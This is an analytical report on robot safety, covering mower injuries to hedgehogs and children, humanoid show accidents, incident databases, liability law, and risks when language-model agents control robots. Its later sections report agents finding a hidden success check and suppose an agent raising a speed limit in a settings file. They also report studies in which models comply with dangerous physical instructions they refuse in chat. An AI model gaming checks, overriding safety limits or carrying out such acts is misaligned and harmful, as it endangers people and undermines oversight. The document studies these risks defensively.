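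The reports also came from volunteers, and several large rescue centres were too busy to take part. The true number of injured hedgehogs is probably much higher than 370, because wounded animals hide, but nobody knows how much higher or what share of the population has been injured.

### Children's feet and arms

The product standard for robot mowers is IEC 60335-2-107, whose European counterpart is EN 50636-2-107. The second edition, from 2017, revised the requirements for the manual stop, blade stopping time and restarting, and added a test with a probe shaped like a standing child's foot. An annex explains how lift, tilt, obstruction and rollover sensors work. An amendment, IEC (2021), sets requirements for software and programmable circuits to deal with faults and errors. There appears to be no revision from 2025 or 2026, although in 2023 a working group was preparing a successor in another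 series, IEC 62841.

A mower can pass the foot probe test without recognising a child, but a child might put something other than a foot near the mower.

In a 2018 test by Stiftung Warentest, Germany's leading consumer association, all eight mowers recognised a standing child, but two didn't stop for a crawling one, according to The Star (2018). Galaxus' *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest* reports that in another of the association's tests, no mower injured the dummy of a child's foot, but almost all of them cut a wooden stick 4 centimetres thick that stood in for the child's arm. Makers had apparently solved the problem of injuries to feet, which the standard tests for, but not the very similar problem of injuries to arms.

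Well-documented injuries to children from robot mowers are hard to find. Such injuries may be rare, or records may not distinguish robots from other mowers. *Lawnmowers cause children serious injuries of the extremities requiring surgical treatment* (Koskimäki and Sinikumpu, 2026) covers ten children who needed surgery at a Finnish hospital over 15 years. Ride-on mowers caused eight of the injuries. *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries* reports that mowers of all kinds injure about 10,000 children a year in the United States, and that about 5% of the injuries lead to amputation. Robot mowers have smaller blades than ride-on mowers, but they work with no adult at the controls.

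Regulators have also dealt with basic mechanical faults. The US consumer product regulator announced a recall of about 530 LawnBott mowers because the blades kept turning when somebody lifted the machine and because a foot could get past the shield (CPSC, 2008). Better object recognition would not have been the obvious way to fix either fault, and the importer offered a repair.

### Night bans and the makers' replies

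Several German authorities have banned robot mowers from running at night to protect hedgehogs. Stadt Aachen's *Igelschutz* (2026) announced a ban across the Aachen region from 1 September 2026, covering the hours from half an hour before sunset to half an hour after sunrise. The city argues that current detection systems don't reliably recognise hedgehogs. The district of Kassel introduced a night ban in July, and wasn't the first in its state to do so, according to ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026). Tierschutz Austria's *Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter* lists Cologne, Leipzig, Düsseldorf, Bremen and Mainz among the cities with bans. In April, animal and environmental groups asked the German government for a nationwide ban, which the association of German cities had already demanded.

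These bans cause owners little inconvenience. In midsummer, the night in Aachen lasts about seven and a half hours and the mower must stay parked for eight and a half, which leaves more than 15 hours for mowing. Around the autumn equinox, it can still mow for about 11 hours a day, which is plenty for most gardens.

The government of the Swiss canton of Bern opposes a similar ban, according to Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026). It says injuring a protected animal is already an offence, and it would rather punish actual harm than risky behaviour. It also lacks the staff to check gardens at night, and wants to inform owners and encourage more natural gardens. The cantonal parliament has not yet debated the proposal.

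Bern's point about staff is reasonable, but a law against actual harm is even harder to enforce. The owner is asleep when the mower hits the hedgehog, and the animal often crawls away. If somebody finds it two days later in another garden, nobody can tell which mower hit it. But a neighbour can easily notice a mower running at midnight.

Makers reply that their machines are improving. *Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Stihl pointed to technical changes in its newer models. The claim is plausible, because the 2023 experiment found newer mowers less harmful. Husqvarna lists its pivoting blades, a delay that lets small animals leave before the blades start, and an optional routine that parks the mower from sunset to sunrise. In 2026 it also launched a camera system that it says can detect and avoid hedgehogs. Another company, eufy, showed a mower with thermal imaging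 at a Berlin trade fair in September, which could help in the dark, where ordinary cameras work least well. Neither system appears to have undergone anything like the proposed 120-run test yet.

### Recognition, weaker hardware or a timetable?

Suppose a mower with fixed blades runs at night and would hit ten hedgehogs a year. In the 2021 figures, the injury rate per collision was roughly 54% for fixed blades and 14% for pivoting ones. Suppose also, using figures invented for illustration, that running only by day prevents nine in ten encounters and that a camera detects eight in ten hedgehogs in time.

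| Measure | Injured hedgehogs per year |
|---|---|
| None | 10 × 0.54 = 5.4 |
| Pivoting blades | 10 × 0.14 = 1.4 |
| Camera | 10 × 0.2 × 0.54 ≈ 1.1 |
| Daylight only | 10 × 0.1 × 0.54 ≈ 0.5 |
| All three | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 0.03 |

Each measure removes a share of the risk that the others leave, so a mediocre camera is still worth having on a mower that already has safer blades and a daytime schedule. This assumes that the measures fail independently, which is optimistic, because a young animal that wanders out by day may also be too small for the camera to detect.

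Makers like recognition because it is the only one of the three approaches that lets the machine work anywhere at any time. But a mower with a camera trained on hedgehogs may miss a toad and injure it, whereas a parked mower can't hurt either animal. For vacuums, recognition was the right way to deal with pet waste, because a weaker brush would still have smeared it, and a miss ruins a carpet but doesn't injure anyone.

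Weaker hardware protects even what no test covered, such as a child's arm. However, a blade that folds back when it hits a hedgehog also folds back when it hits a thick stem, and a vacuum brush that stops at the first resistance will leave dirt in a deep carpet.

A mowing timetable is cheap and needs no new sensors, but it protects only those who keep regular hours, as hedgehogs mostly do. Children don't keep regular hours, and a ban on night mowing shifts mowing to the hours when they are most likely to be on the lawn. The equivalent limit for children is to run the mower only when the garden is empty, which an adult has to check.

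Makers could also deal with much of Bern's enforcement problem by selling every mower with the night routine on by default, since most owners would probably never change the setting.

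## Investigating and reporting incidents

When a robot mower cuts a hedgehog at night, usually nobody learns which mower did it. Most accidents in which humanoid robots hurt people have happened in front of crowds, so there is often a video, but it shows only how the robot moved. To prevent another accident, an investigator also has to find out what objective the software was following, what the sensors had detected and whether the robot had any way to stop.

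Investigators also need to know how the robot produced the movement. It may have played back a script, followed a learned policy or been controlled remotely. Many robots combine these methods. For example, an operator may press a button that starts a scripted kick while a learned controller keeps the robot balanced. If the kick hits a child, retraining the balance controller won't prevent it from happening again.

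The humanoid accidents described here happened at shows and tests rather than in homes, and a patrol robot hit a toddler in a shopping centre.

### A fall and a bleeding nose

A video that spread in February 2026 shows a Unitree G1 humanoid losing its balance in front of a crowd in China. Landymore reports in *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* that a man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it. The robot hit the ground, thrashed its limbs and struck him in the nose, which bled.

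The usual explanation comes from a single post on X by Eren Chen, who claims to work for another robotics company, Booster Robotics. Chen wrote that Unitree's robot "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". Engineers do use reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, to train humanoids to get up. Huang, Ren and colleagues present one such method in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*.

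Such training could easily produce violent movements. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each second it is upright in a ten-second trial. It scores 9 if it flings itself up in one second and 6 if it rises gently in four. Unless the designer subtracts more than 3 points for flailing, training will favour the violent movement.

However, nobody appears to have published Unitree's training objective or shown that a getting-up policy was running. A balance controller might thrash in the same way once the feet leave the ground, or the performance routine might have continued. Landymore notes that other G1s often, but not always, thrash when they fall, which fits all of these explanations. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that another robot fell and then kicked towards the performers at a school sports day in Xinjiang. The article attributes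 this to confusion caused by too many people but gives no evidence.

A penalty for getting up violently would help only if Chen is right. It would be better for the joints to switch to damping after any fall, and for the robot to get up only after somebody has checked that nobody is within reach. That should help whichever controller caused the thrashing. Staff also have to let the robot fall instead of trying to catch it, which is difficult when it costs more than $13,000. A homeowner would probably try to catch it too.

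### Children hit at shows

The best-documented case happened on 12 November 2025, when a kindergarten class visited the science museum in Xiangyang. According to the mother's description of the security footage in 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a worker steered a humanoid towards the children, and it took two steps forward and spun with its leg raised. Its foot hit a five-year-old girl who was standing still. She lost four baby teeth, two of them during treatment, and needed three stitches. The company that operated the museum's shows confirmed that the robot came from Unitree, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026).

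The museum said that the operator misjudged the distance and made a mistake with the controls. It is therefore reasonably clear that the robot was under remote control, but less clear what the operator's mistake was. It may have been choosing the wrong movement, or the right one at the wrong moment. The family asked for the operator's qualifications, the training records, the robot's logs and an investigation report, and the mother said in August 2026 that nobody had produced any of them. 羊城晚报 (2026) reports that local authorities later described the session as a test rehearsal, not a public show. That makes it harder to excuse having a circle of small children around the robot. The parties have since settled on undisclosed terms, so a court may never examine the logs.

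A rigid barrier would have prevented the kick from reaching the girl. Software could also have blocked high kicks until a second person confirmed that the area was empty, so that one operator's mistake wasn't enough to injure a child.

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid in a clown wig kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang. His mother said he was not seriously hurt. NDTV identifies the robot as a G1, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* calls it a likely G1 and says nobody has established the exact cause of the kick. The kick resembled the rest of the show, so it was probably scripted, but an operator may have started it. A barrier would have helped in either case, but 中国新闻周刊 reports that there was none and that many children were standing close by. The parents reported the kick to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a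 boy mid-show* (2026).

A cordon gives little protection if it is too close to the robot. On 21 March 2026, a dancing humanoid in Shaanxi province swung its arm into a boy's face. NDTV (2026) reports that it was performing inside a cordoned-off area and continued its programmed routine as handlers pulled it away. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* places the accident in a shopping mall and says the robot "failed to detect the child". But neither account shows that the robot was using its sensors to look for people. If it was only playing back a dance, a better detector would have made no difference unless its output could stop the dance. Moving the cordon back would have been simpler than adding such a system. For example, if the arm reaches 60 centimetres, the robot drifts 50 centimetres as it dances and a child can lean 50 centimetres over the tape,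 the tape has to be at least 1.6 metres from the robot's starting position.

Another accident that month, at a mall in Linyi, suggests that some show robots lack a safe way to stop mid-routine. Children climbed over the cordon despite warnings, and a robot's leg hit a boy during a martial arts routine. An employee of the rental company said the robot couldn't quickly stop a routine once it had received the command, according to 第一财经's *机器人表演伤人，谁该负责？* (2026). Cutting the power could have made the humanoid fall on the boy, so it needed a stop that ended the routine with both feet on the floor. Zhou Di, an engineer interviewed for the article, recommends rigid barriers around kicking robots, limits on force and range of movement, and a stop button within reach. Zhou says many shows leave such limits off to make the performance more spectacular.

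People's reactions can also contribute to an accident. In February 2026, a humanoid robot and an elderly spectator collided at a mall in Chengdu. 中国新闻周刊 reports that the robot left its planned path and knocked over the spectator, who couldn't get out of the way in time. Witnesses quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said the spectator ran into the robot while trying to avoid it. Both accounts could be true, and in either case it would have helped to stop the robot as soon as it left its path, provided it could measure its position correctly.

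### A patrol robot and a toddler

On 7 July 2016, a 136-kilogram Knightscope K5 security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy while patrolling autonomously at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. Crowe (2016) reports both sides' accounts in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*. The boy's mother said the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and kept moving, and it reportedly ran over his foot. Knightscope said the robot veered left to avoid him, he ran backwards into it, and it stopped. The boy had a scrape and some swelling.

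Knightscope added that the sensors had registered no vibration alert and that the motors had not faulted, as they would have on meeting an obstacle. But both sides agree that the robot and the boy touched, so these sensors missed a collision with a child. A soft, pressure-sensitive skirt close to the floor would have been useful whichever account is right.

The company also published that its robots had run for more than 35,000 hours without any earlier reported incident. The reports on the humanoid accidents don't include a usage figure. By the method used earlier for home trials, one injury in 35,000 hours is consistent with a true rate as high as one in about 7,400 hours. The parents said a security guard had told them that another child was hurt days before. If so, the limit rises to about one in 5,600 hours.

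### Why there are no reports from homes

There appear to be no published reports of a humanoid injuring a person or a pet inside a home. When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025) recorded privacy concerns but no actual harm. Robot vacuums and mowers have injured people and animals, so reports about humanoids are probably lacking mainly because very few humanoids are in homes.

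Accidents at home are also less likely to become public. The Xiangyang accident happened in a museum in front of a kindergarten class, yet it took nine months to attract wide attention. If a robot hurts an employee who is testing it at home, the public may never find out. Near misses are even easier to overlook. Landymore mentions a Figure whistleblower who said a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and gashed a refrigerator's steel door.

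The closest home case involves a stationary machine. Tushnet (2026), in *Deadly automatic litterbox might be falsely advertised as "safe"*, describes a New York lawsuit over a self-cleaning litter box that allegedly killed the owners' cat. The company had advertised that the box always stayed partly open so that it couldn't trap a pet. A household robot that closes a drawer or a dryer door could cause the same kind of accident.

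### What the incident databases leave out

Two public collections cover these accidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news stories. At the AI Incident Database, human editors group reports about the same event. Both depend heavily on the press, so the number of reports mainly reflects how newsworthy an accident is. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 51* lists 27 reports on the toddler in Palo Alto, and links to incidents in which a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant (27 reports) and a security robot ended up in a fountain (29 reports).

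The OECD monitor distinguishes incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which could lead to harm, but applies the distinction inconsistently. In December 2025, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot that was copying a person's movements kicked an engineer. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) classifies this as an incident based on one article and as a hazard based on another. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* classifies an event in Tianjin as an incident although nobody reported an injury.

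The stated causes are even less reliable. The Tianjin entry lists the cause as a "programming or sensor error", which could describe almost any malfunction. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* attributes the Xiangyang kick partly to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", whereas the museum blamed the operator. Anyone who counted causes from these summaries would probably overestimate how often the robot's own decisions caused an injury.

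Neither collection appears to record how many hours robots ran without an accident, so a rise in reports doesn't mean that robots are becoming more dangerous. 中国新闻周刊 cites a forecast that China's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. If the number of shows grew tenfold and the number of injuries fivefold, injuries per show would halve even though reports increased.

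The collections still help makers find hazards. A maker who reads about the February fall can add "a person tries to catch the robot" to its risk assessment without knowing how common such accidents are or why the robot thrashed.

Finding the cause requires an investigator with access to the machine. Luo Sikai, a lawyer interviewed by 第一财经, points out that after a car crash in China, the traffic police issue a document that divides responsibility. Robot accidents usually have no neutral body to do this, so victims have to go to court.

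### Who has to report an accident

In the United States, section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies that make, import, distribute or sell consumer products to report certain safety problems to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, even if nobody has been hurt. A company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a product breaks certain safety rules, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the company isn't sure whether it must report, it can normally investigate for up to ten working days. Consumers can also report incidents at SaferProducts.gov.

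Under the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, if a product causes an accident that kills someone or seriously harms their health or safety, the manufacturer must notify the authorities in the country where the accident happened "without undue delay" after learning of it. Importers and distributors who hear of such an accident must tell the manufacturer. EU law separately requires companies to act and inform the authorities when they believe a product is dangerous, even if it has not hurt anyone.

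If a home robot spills hot tea beside a baby and nobody is burned, the EU's duty to report accidents wouldn't apply. In the United States, the maker would have to report the spill if it pointed to a sufficiently serious defect, such as a gripper that opens by itself. Neither law requires makers to publish regular totals of near misses and hours of use, so regulators could receive every required report and still not be able to calculate how often home robots hurt people.

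### What changes in liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. As under the 1985 directive, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive explicitly classes software, including AI, as a product. The company that supplied a robot's vision-language-action model could therefore be liable along with the company that built the robot. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update or by its failure to supply a safety update.

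The new rules on evidence may matter most. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A family that asked for a home robot's logs after an accident would be in a much stronger position than the family in Xiangyang. But the directive covers defective products, so a claim against a careless operator would still depend on other law.

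The directive also removes a €500 threshold for property damage, which would have excluded claims for many broken vases. Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. It could become important in unfamiliar situations, but it would be hard to use for a lamp cord caught around a pitcher, since researchers have already described that hazard in print.

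American claimants have three main arguments: the design was defective, the maker built the robot incorrectly, or the maker failed to warn users. Ian Stewart, a litigator writing for CLM, thinks failure to warn may be the easiest at first. He also asks what counts as the design if a robot keeps learning after sale. Investigators could answer much of that question from a record of the exact model version running at the time of the incident. Stewart lists this version, the decision logs and the sensor data as evidence a case would need.

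### What an incident log should contain

The public cases suggest which records a household robot should keep.

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Time, task, room and total hours of operation | Without hours, nobody can calculate an injury rate |
| Version | Hardware, software, model weights and settings | An update may have changed the robot's behaviour |
| Command | The exact instruction, who gave it and when | In Xiangyang, this could show what the operator's mistake was |
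| Controller | Whether each movement was scripted, learned or remotely controlled, and every switch between controllers | This could show whether the G1 was trying to get up |
| Perception | Sensor data, the people and animals detected, and any detectors switched off | In Shaanxi, this could show whether the robot was checking for people |
| Safety layer | Movements it changed or blocked, and limits in force | Somebody may have relaxed a force limit |
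| Fallback | Each request to stop, its source and the delay before the robot obeyed | In Linyi, this could show whether a stop was possible |
| Contact | Joint positions, speeds, forces and the load | This could settle whether the K5 stopped |
| Outcome | Injuries, damage and later complications | Two of the girl's four teeth fell out during treatment |

The robot should record the same fields for near misses, such as an unplanned contact that hurts nobody.

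Movement data is small enough to include in incident records. For a humanoid with 29 joints, recording the position, speed and torque of each joint 1,000 times a second produces 29 × 3 × 1,000 = 87,000 numbers a second. At 4 bytes each, that is about 21 megabytes a minute. The robot could hold the last few minutes of data, overwriting anything older, and save a permanent copy whenever it falls, makes a protective stop or detects an unexpected contact.

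An automatic trigger can miss an accident. The K5 registered no vibration alert when it touched the toddler, so a log triggered by such alerts would have saved nothing. Anyone in the room should therefore be able to save a recording with a button or a spoken request. To protect the household's privacy, the robot could encrypt video and keep it on board until an investigation requires it.

The EU's Machinery Regulation will require makers to keep safety-function data for one year. That is too short for an injury claim, because the new liability directive gives people three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Makers should keep accident records at least that long and promptly give the injured person a copy, since the company holding the only log may also be the one that has to pay compensation.

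## Which lessons hold for general-purpose AI agents that control robots

An incident log has to record what produced each movement. Until recently that was a script, a learned policy or a remote operator, but in 2026 general-purpose language models became another source. The same models that write code and answer questions now plan chores for robots, and some send target positions directly to a robot's arms. They were not trained for a particular robot or set of chores, so owners will ask them to do things that no maker has tested.

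### From fetching butter to running a humanoid

In late 2025, language models were bad at using robots to do simple errands. In Butter-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, they directed a robot vacuum through the steps of delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Within about a week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and got it to paint a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

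Its successor can control a simulated humanoid. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. Over ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation run, but in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

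Physical robots are improving quickly too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that average success on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) now ranks language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every model built for the purpose, but adds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Performance also depends heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller.

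Companies also continue to develop dedicated robot models. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) reports that the company designed the model to help robots operate more safely in unstructured surroundings, which include most homes.

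### A slow planner and a fast body

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes dividing the robot's software into three systems, numbered from the top down, so that the robot can use a model that reasons well but slowly.

System 2 is the general-purpose model and its "harness", the software that gives it observations, tools and memory and checks its work. System 1 is a set of skills that the model can call, such as grasping a mug or planning a path. System 0 controls the body and keeps it balanced, updating every 1 to 20 milliseconds. The fast monitor described earlier runs alongside these systems. It can slow or stop the body without waiting for the model, and it can interrupt the model when something changes the task.

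In the tea example, System 2 decides to fetch the mug, calls the grasping skill and checks that the gripper is holding the mug. System 0 keeps the robot steady on the way to the sofa. If a child runs up, the monitor immediately slows the robot, and System 2 then decides where to put the tea.

The robot can't rely on System 2 to slow it down. In RT-Safe, a simulated city-navigation test, GPT-6 Astra took 7.7 seconds per decision on the hardest routes. A robot moving at 0.8 metres per second travels about 6 metres in that time, more than the length of many living rooms.

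The monitor reacts only to events that its rules or its small model cover. It would probably detect a child, but it would miss a lamp cord going tight unless it had a rule about unexpected resistance. The design also lets System 2 skip the skills and send target positions directly to System 0. This helps when no suitable skill exists, but the robot then loses any precautions developers built into its skills, such as a gentle grip for glass.

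### Three assumptions that fail in a home

Language models learned to work as agents mainly on computers, where conditions are unusually forgiving. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* compares software agents with robots, and three of the differences matter most for safety.

A software agent can usually undo its actions. A coding agent that breaks a program can restore an earlier version, but a robot can't restore a smashed vase. Even retrying a command can do damage. If a command to pour tea times out, the robot may have already poured it, and repeating the command may make the cup overflow. The robot has to look at the cup before the agent tries again.

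A program also waits while the agent thinks, and many simulated robot tests likewise pause the scene during each decision. When researchers let RT-Safe keep running during decisions on its hard routes, collisions rose 12.3-fold and the share of runs that were both successful and safe fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. Task completion barely changed, so counting only completed tasks would not have revealed the problem.

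Finally, a software tool's report of success is usually true, but on a robot, "grasp complete" may mean only that the gripper closed. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* separates four questions: did the robot accept the command, did the movement end, did it have the intended physical effect, and is that what the person wanted? Agents often rely on the tool's report. When researchers stopped the tools in one set of simulated tasks from revealing whether the task had succeeded, one system's average score fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and another's fell from 42.0 to 26.1.

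Robot hardware also wears out. One simulation study changed only the hardware and its setup, including the camera mounting, calibration and gripper pads. At the most severe setting, average success across eight vision-language-action models fell from 93.2% to 50.9%. A robot that passed its tests may therefore behave differently months later, even with the same software.

### A safety layer that the agent cannot bypass

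A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may carry them out with a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models five dangerous instructions. One was to stab "the thing that's not the bread" while a baby doll lay nearby. The others involved putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium power bank in water, and pouring ammonia and bleach into the same cup.

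| How the model responded | Models | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| In text | 7 | 73% |
| Controlling a simulated robot's grippers | 7 | 19% |
| Controlling a physical robot's grippers | 6 | 18% of 612 trials |
| Controlling a physical robot's joints | 3 | 41% of 252 trials |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the physical robot. The test used only one wording for each instruction, so other phrasings might give different percentages, but the drop is too large to dismiss. A robot maker that relies on a model's refusals needs to measure them on the robot.

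Another reason to put protection outside the model is that some agents now rewrite their own tools, skills and recovery rules. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a study in which agents found a hidden success check within a single session. Such an agent could also find a speed limit in an ordinary settings file and raise it to finish a chore sooner. Tsai and colleagues note that a compromised safety mechanism needs a separate security analysis. For an agent that writes code, that analysis should be part of the basic design. It would be sensible to run the safety layer on its own processor and give the agent no way to change it.

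The case against relying on such a layer is that it blocks only what it can measure. A robot can put a can of compressed air on a burner without exceeding any limit on speed or force. To block that movement, the layer would need to identify the can and the burner, probably with another model that could make the same mistake.

Limits can also make a capable robot worse at its job. In a simulated test, restricting agents to ready-made skills raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 11% to 63% but cut GPT-6 Astra's from 92% to 61%. Makers should therefore restrict dangerous outcomes and let the agent choose its method. With that qualification, this lesson holds better than the others because it doesn't depend on how the agent reasons.

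### Accepting an unfinished task

An agent that accepts almost any request will often start jobs it can't finish, so stopping safely without finishing matters more for it. Tests and training can discourage this. For example, Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for progress and counts its dishwasher task as a success when the dish rests in the rack and the robot's hands are clear. A model that detected a crack and put the dish back on the table would score lower than one that loaded it anyway.

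Agents also rarely reconsider a task once they have begun it. Of the 214 safety refusals that Sun and colleagues recorded on the physical robot, only 12 came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the relevant clue was already clear in the first image. This suggests the models check for danger only at the start, which is a serious weakness in a home where a baby can crawl in at any moment.

The argument against rewarding unfinished tasks is that an agent could learn to give up whenever a job becomes difficult. Stopping can also be inefficient. One analysis found that if every alarm makes the robot stop and start again, the wasted restarts outweigh the savings once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 2% to 3%, even with an ideal failure detector. That calculation concerns efficiency, so preventing a scald could justify many more false alarms.

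The lesson of giving robots credit for stopping safely holds for general-purpose agents if somebody checks the result. An agent can be wrong when it reports that it stopped safely, just as it can when it reports success. A tester or a separate sensor should confirm that the hob is off and the mug is out of reach before the agent gets credit for stopping.

### Treating unresolved facts as unsafe

Uncertainty sometimes makes language models more careful. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the physical robot's joints, it refused half of the toaster trials because it "cannot verify that the toaster is unplugged and cool". About half of the refusals that came before any movement in the doll trials were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant.

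But models are poor at detecting when they lack information. In a test of questions that couldn't be answered from the available observations, the best model recognised 43% as unanswerable, compared with 91% for people. An agent that doesn't detect a gap in its information won't treat that gap as unsafe.

Telling a model what the objects are isn't enough to make it refuse requests when it controls a robot. Sun and colleagues gave models an exact list of the objects. The models refused 172 of 210 requests involving the burner, the toaster and the power bank when they acted as text assistants planning for a robot, but none when they controlled simulated grippers with the same list.

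The rule therefore works best when the harness enforces it for dangerous actions that the maker has listed. For example, before the robot puts anything on a heat source, the harness could require recent evidence that the object is safe to heat. If each check needs two model calls of 18.6 seconds, GPT-6 Astra's average in one test, 40 checks a day add about 25 minutes. That delay is tolerable for actions involving burners or bleach, but it would be unreasonable for harmless tasks such as picking up socks.

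### Starting narrow and widening on evidence

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* predicts that robots will spread as self-driving taxis have, with companies widening each area of operation only as evidence of safety accumulates. It also proposes giving a robot responsibility in stages, starting with single actions, such as picking up a cup, then complete tasks, then connected sets of tasks, and finally a standing role, such as making breakfast every day.

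The humanoid results support this caution, because success at walking was no evidence of success at laundry. The arithmetic of rare accidents also supports it. If a robot spreads 30,000 injury-free hours evenly over 100 kinds of chore, each chore gets only 300 hours. By the rule of three, 300 hours without an injury exclude only rates above about one injury in 100 hours. A company that tests ten chores instead of 100 can learn much more about each one in the same time.

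Buyers, however, want a general-purpose robot because it can do things nobody planned for. A narrow range also looks wasteful when models double their success rate in two months. A maker could reasonably object to spending a year collecting evidence about a model it will replace within months.

The doubled rate measures completed tasks, though, and a more capable model may complete dangerous ones more reliably. Widening the range gradually still makes sense, but evidence from one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. After each update, the maker should repeat the most important safety tests on a robot before restoring the full range.

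It also has to enforce the range of tasks. Telling a language model to do only laundry relies on the model to comply. The restriction is much stronger if the agent has no access to the skill for operating the hob and can't use its own movement commands to move the robot near the hob.

### Sharing incident records

Robots that run the same model can all make the same mistake. Suppose a dangerous combination, such as an aerosol can beside a hot pan, occurs once in 1,000 robot-days. One household might not encounter it for years, but a fleet of 10,000 robots would encounter it about ten times a day. A report from the first home could protect the rest. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. Few of these robots are in homes so far, but the number that could share a fault is growing fast.

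A log that names only the model would be nearly useless. Published success rates for GPT-6 Astra on one simulated benchmark range from 22% to 85%, depending on the harness and the test conditions. If the agent writes notes and skills as it works, two identical robots may also behave differently after a month in different homes. The log should therefore include the model version, the harness and a copy of the agent's notes and skills.

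Those notes may describe a family's habits, medicines and visitors, which is a good reason not to publish them. Companies may also fear lawsuits, and a record may describe a model that nobody uses any more. Makers could share a short description of the hazard and its cause, and give the full record only to investigators. A description such as "the robot put an aerosol on the hob" would still be useful for testing later models.

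### What weak motors and a single task did for vacuums

The good safety record of robot vacuums applies least to general-purpose agents, because it comes from a light, slow body and a single job. A vacuum that misinterprets an instruction can soil a carpet, but it can't put a power bank in a pan of water.

A robot that lifts laundry baskets and opens oven doors has enough strength and reach to hurt someone. Makers can still borrow part of the vacuum's approach, with soft covers, low speeds near people and motors no stronger than the job requires. But most of the dangerous instructions in Sun and colleagues' test took very little force to carry out.

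A vacuum's maker could also list its hazards because the machine had a single task. An agent makes this harder, even when the machine itself stays the same. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that any robot, or any device connected to the internet, may soon become a tool for AI agents. The maker assessed the vacuum as a floor cleaner, not as one of several devices controlled by the same agent. An agent that also controls the oven could start preheating it without knowing that somebody has stored a plastic tray inside. Each appliance would work as designed, but no manufacturer would have assessed them together.

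Limiting when a robot may act, as the mower timetable does, applies better to general-purpose agents. For example, an owner can allow an agent to use the hob only while an adult is in the kitchen. The agent doesn't have to recognise every danger for this to work, as long as something other than the agent confirms that the adult is there.

### Would better reasoning be enough?

Better models will prevent many accidents. The most common failure Sun and colleagues found was misperception. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never recognised the doll as human-shaped. Other failures look as if a simple prompt might fix them. In the 174 runs where a model complied with the burner instruction, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability. The same models cite these dangers in text, so they failed to apply knowledge they had. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a milder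 case, in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until testers told it to use the handles.

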